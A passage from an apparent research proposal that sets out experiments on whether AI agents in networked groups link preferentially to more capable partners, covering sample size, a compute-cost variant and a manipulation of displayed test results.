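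Thirty groups per version would be enough to detect a strong effect. If capability didn't matter and ties were broken at random, agent 6 would be the best-connected agent in about five of the 30 groups. The chance of it being the best-connected in ten or more would be about 2%.

These versions test only whether agents act on what a link is worth, because the payoff rules make capable agents more valuable by design. A further version would replace the points with real work. Each agent would earn money from its own tasks and could ask its partners for help. In half the groups, helping would use part of a fixed compute budget. In the other half, an agent could help by running extra copies of itself at a fixed price. The researchers could estimate what a link is worth by having the same two agents do their tasks with and without it.

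Some of these groups should start with no links and others with every possible link, because both networks can last when agents adjust how much they do. In a few groups, the researchers could also swap the displayed test results of the strongest and weakest agents. If the weakest agent became a hub but lost its partners once they had seen its work, the agents would be responding to capability. If it kept its partners, the displayed results would be enough to make an agent a hub.
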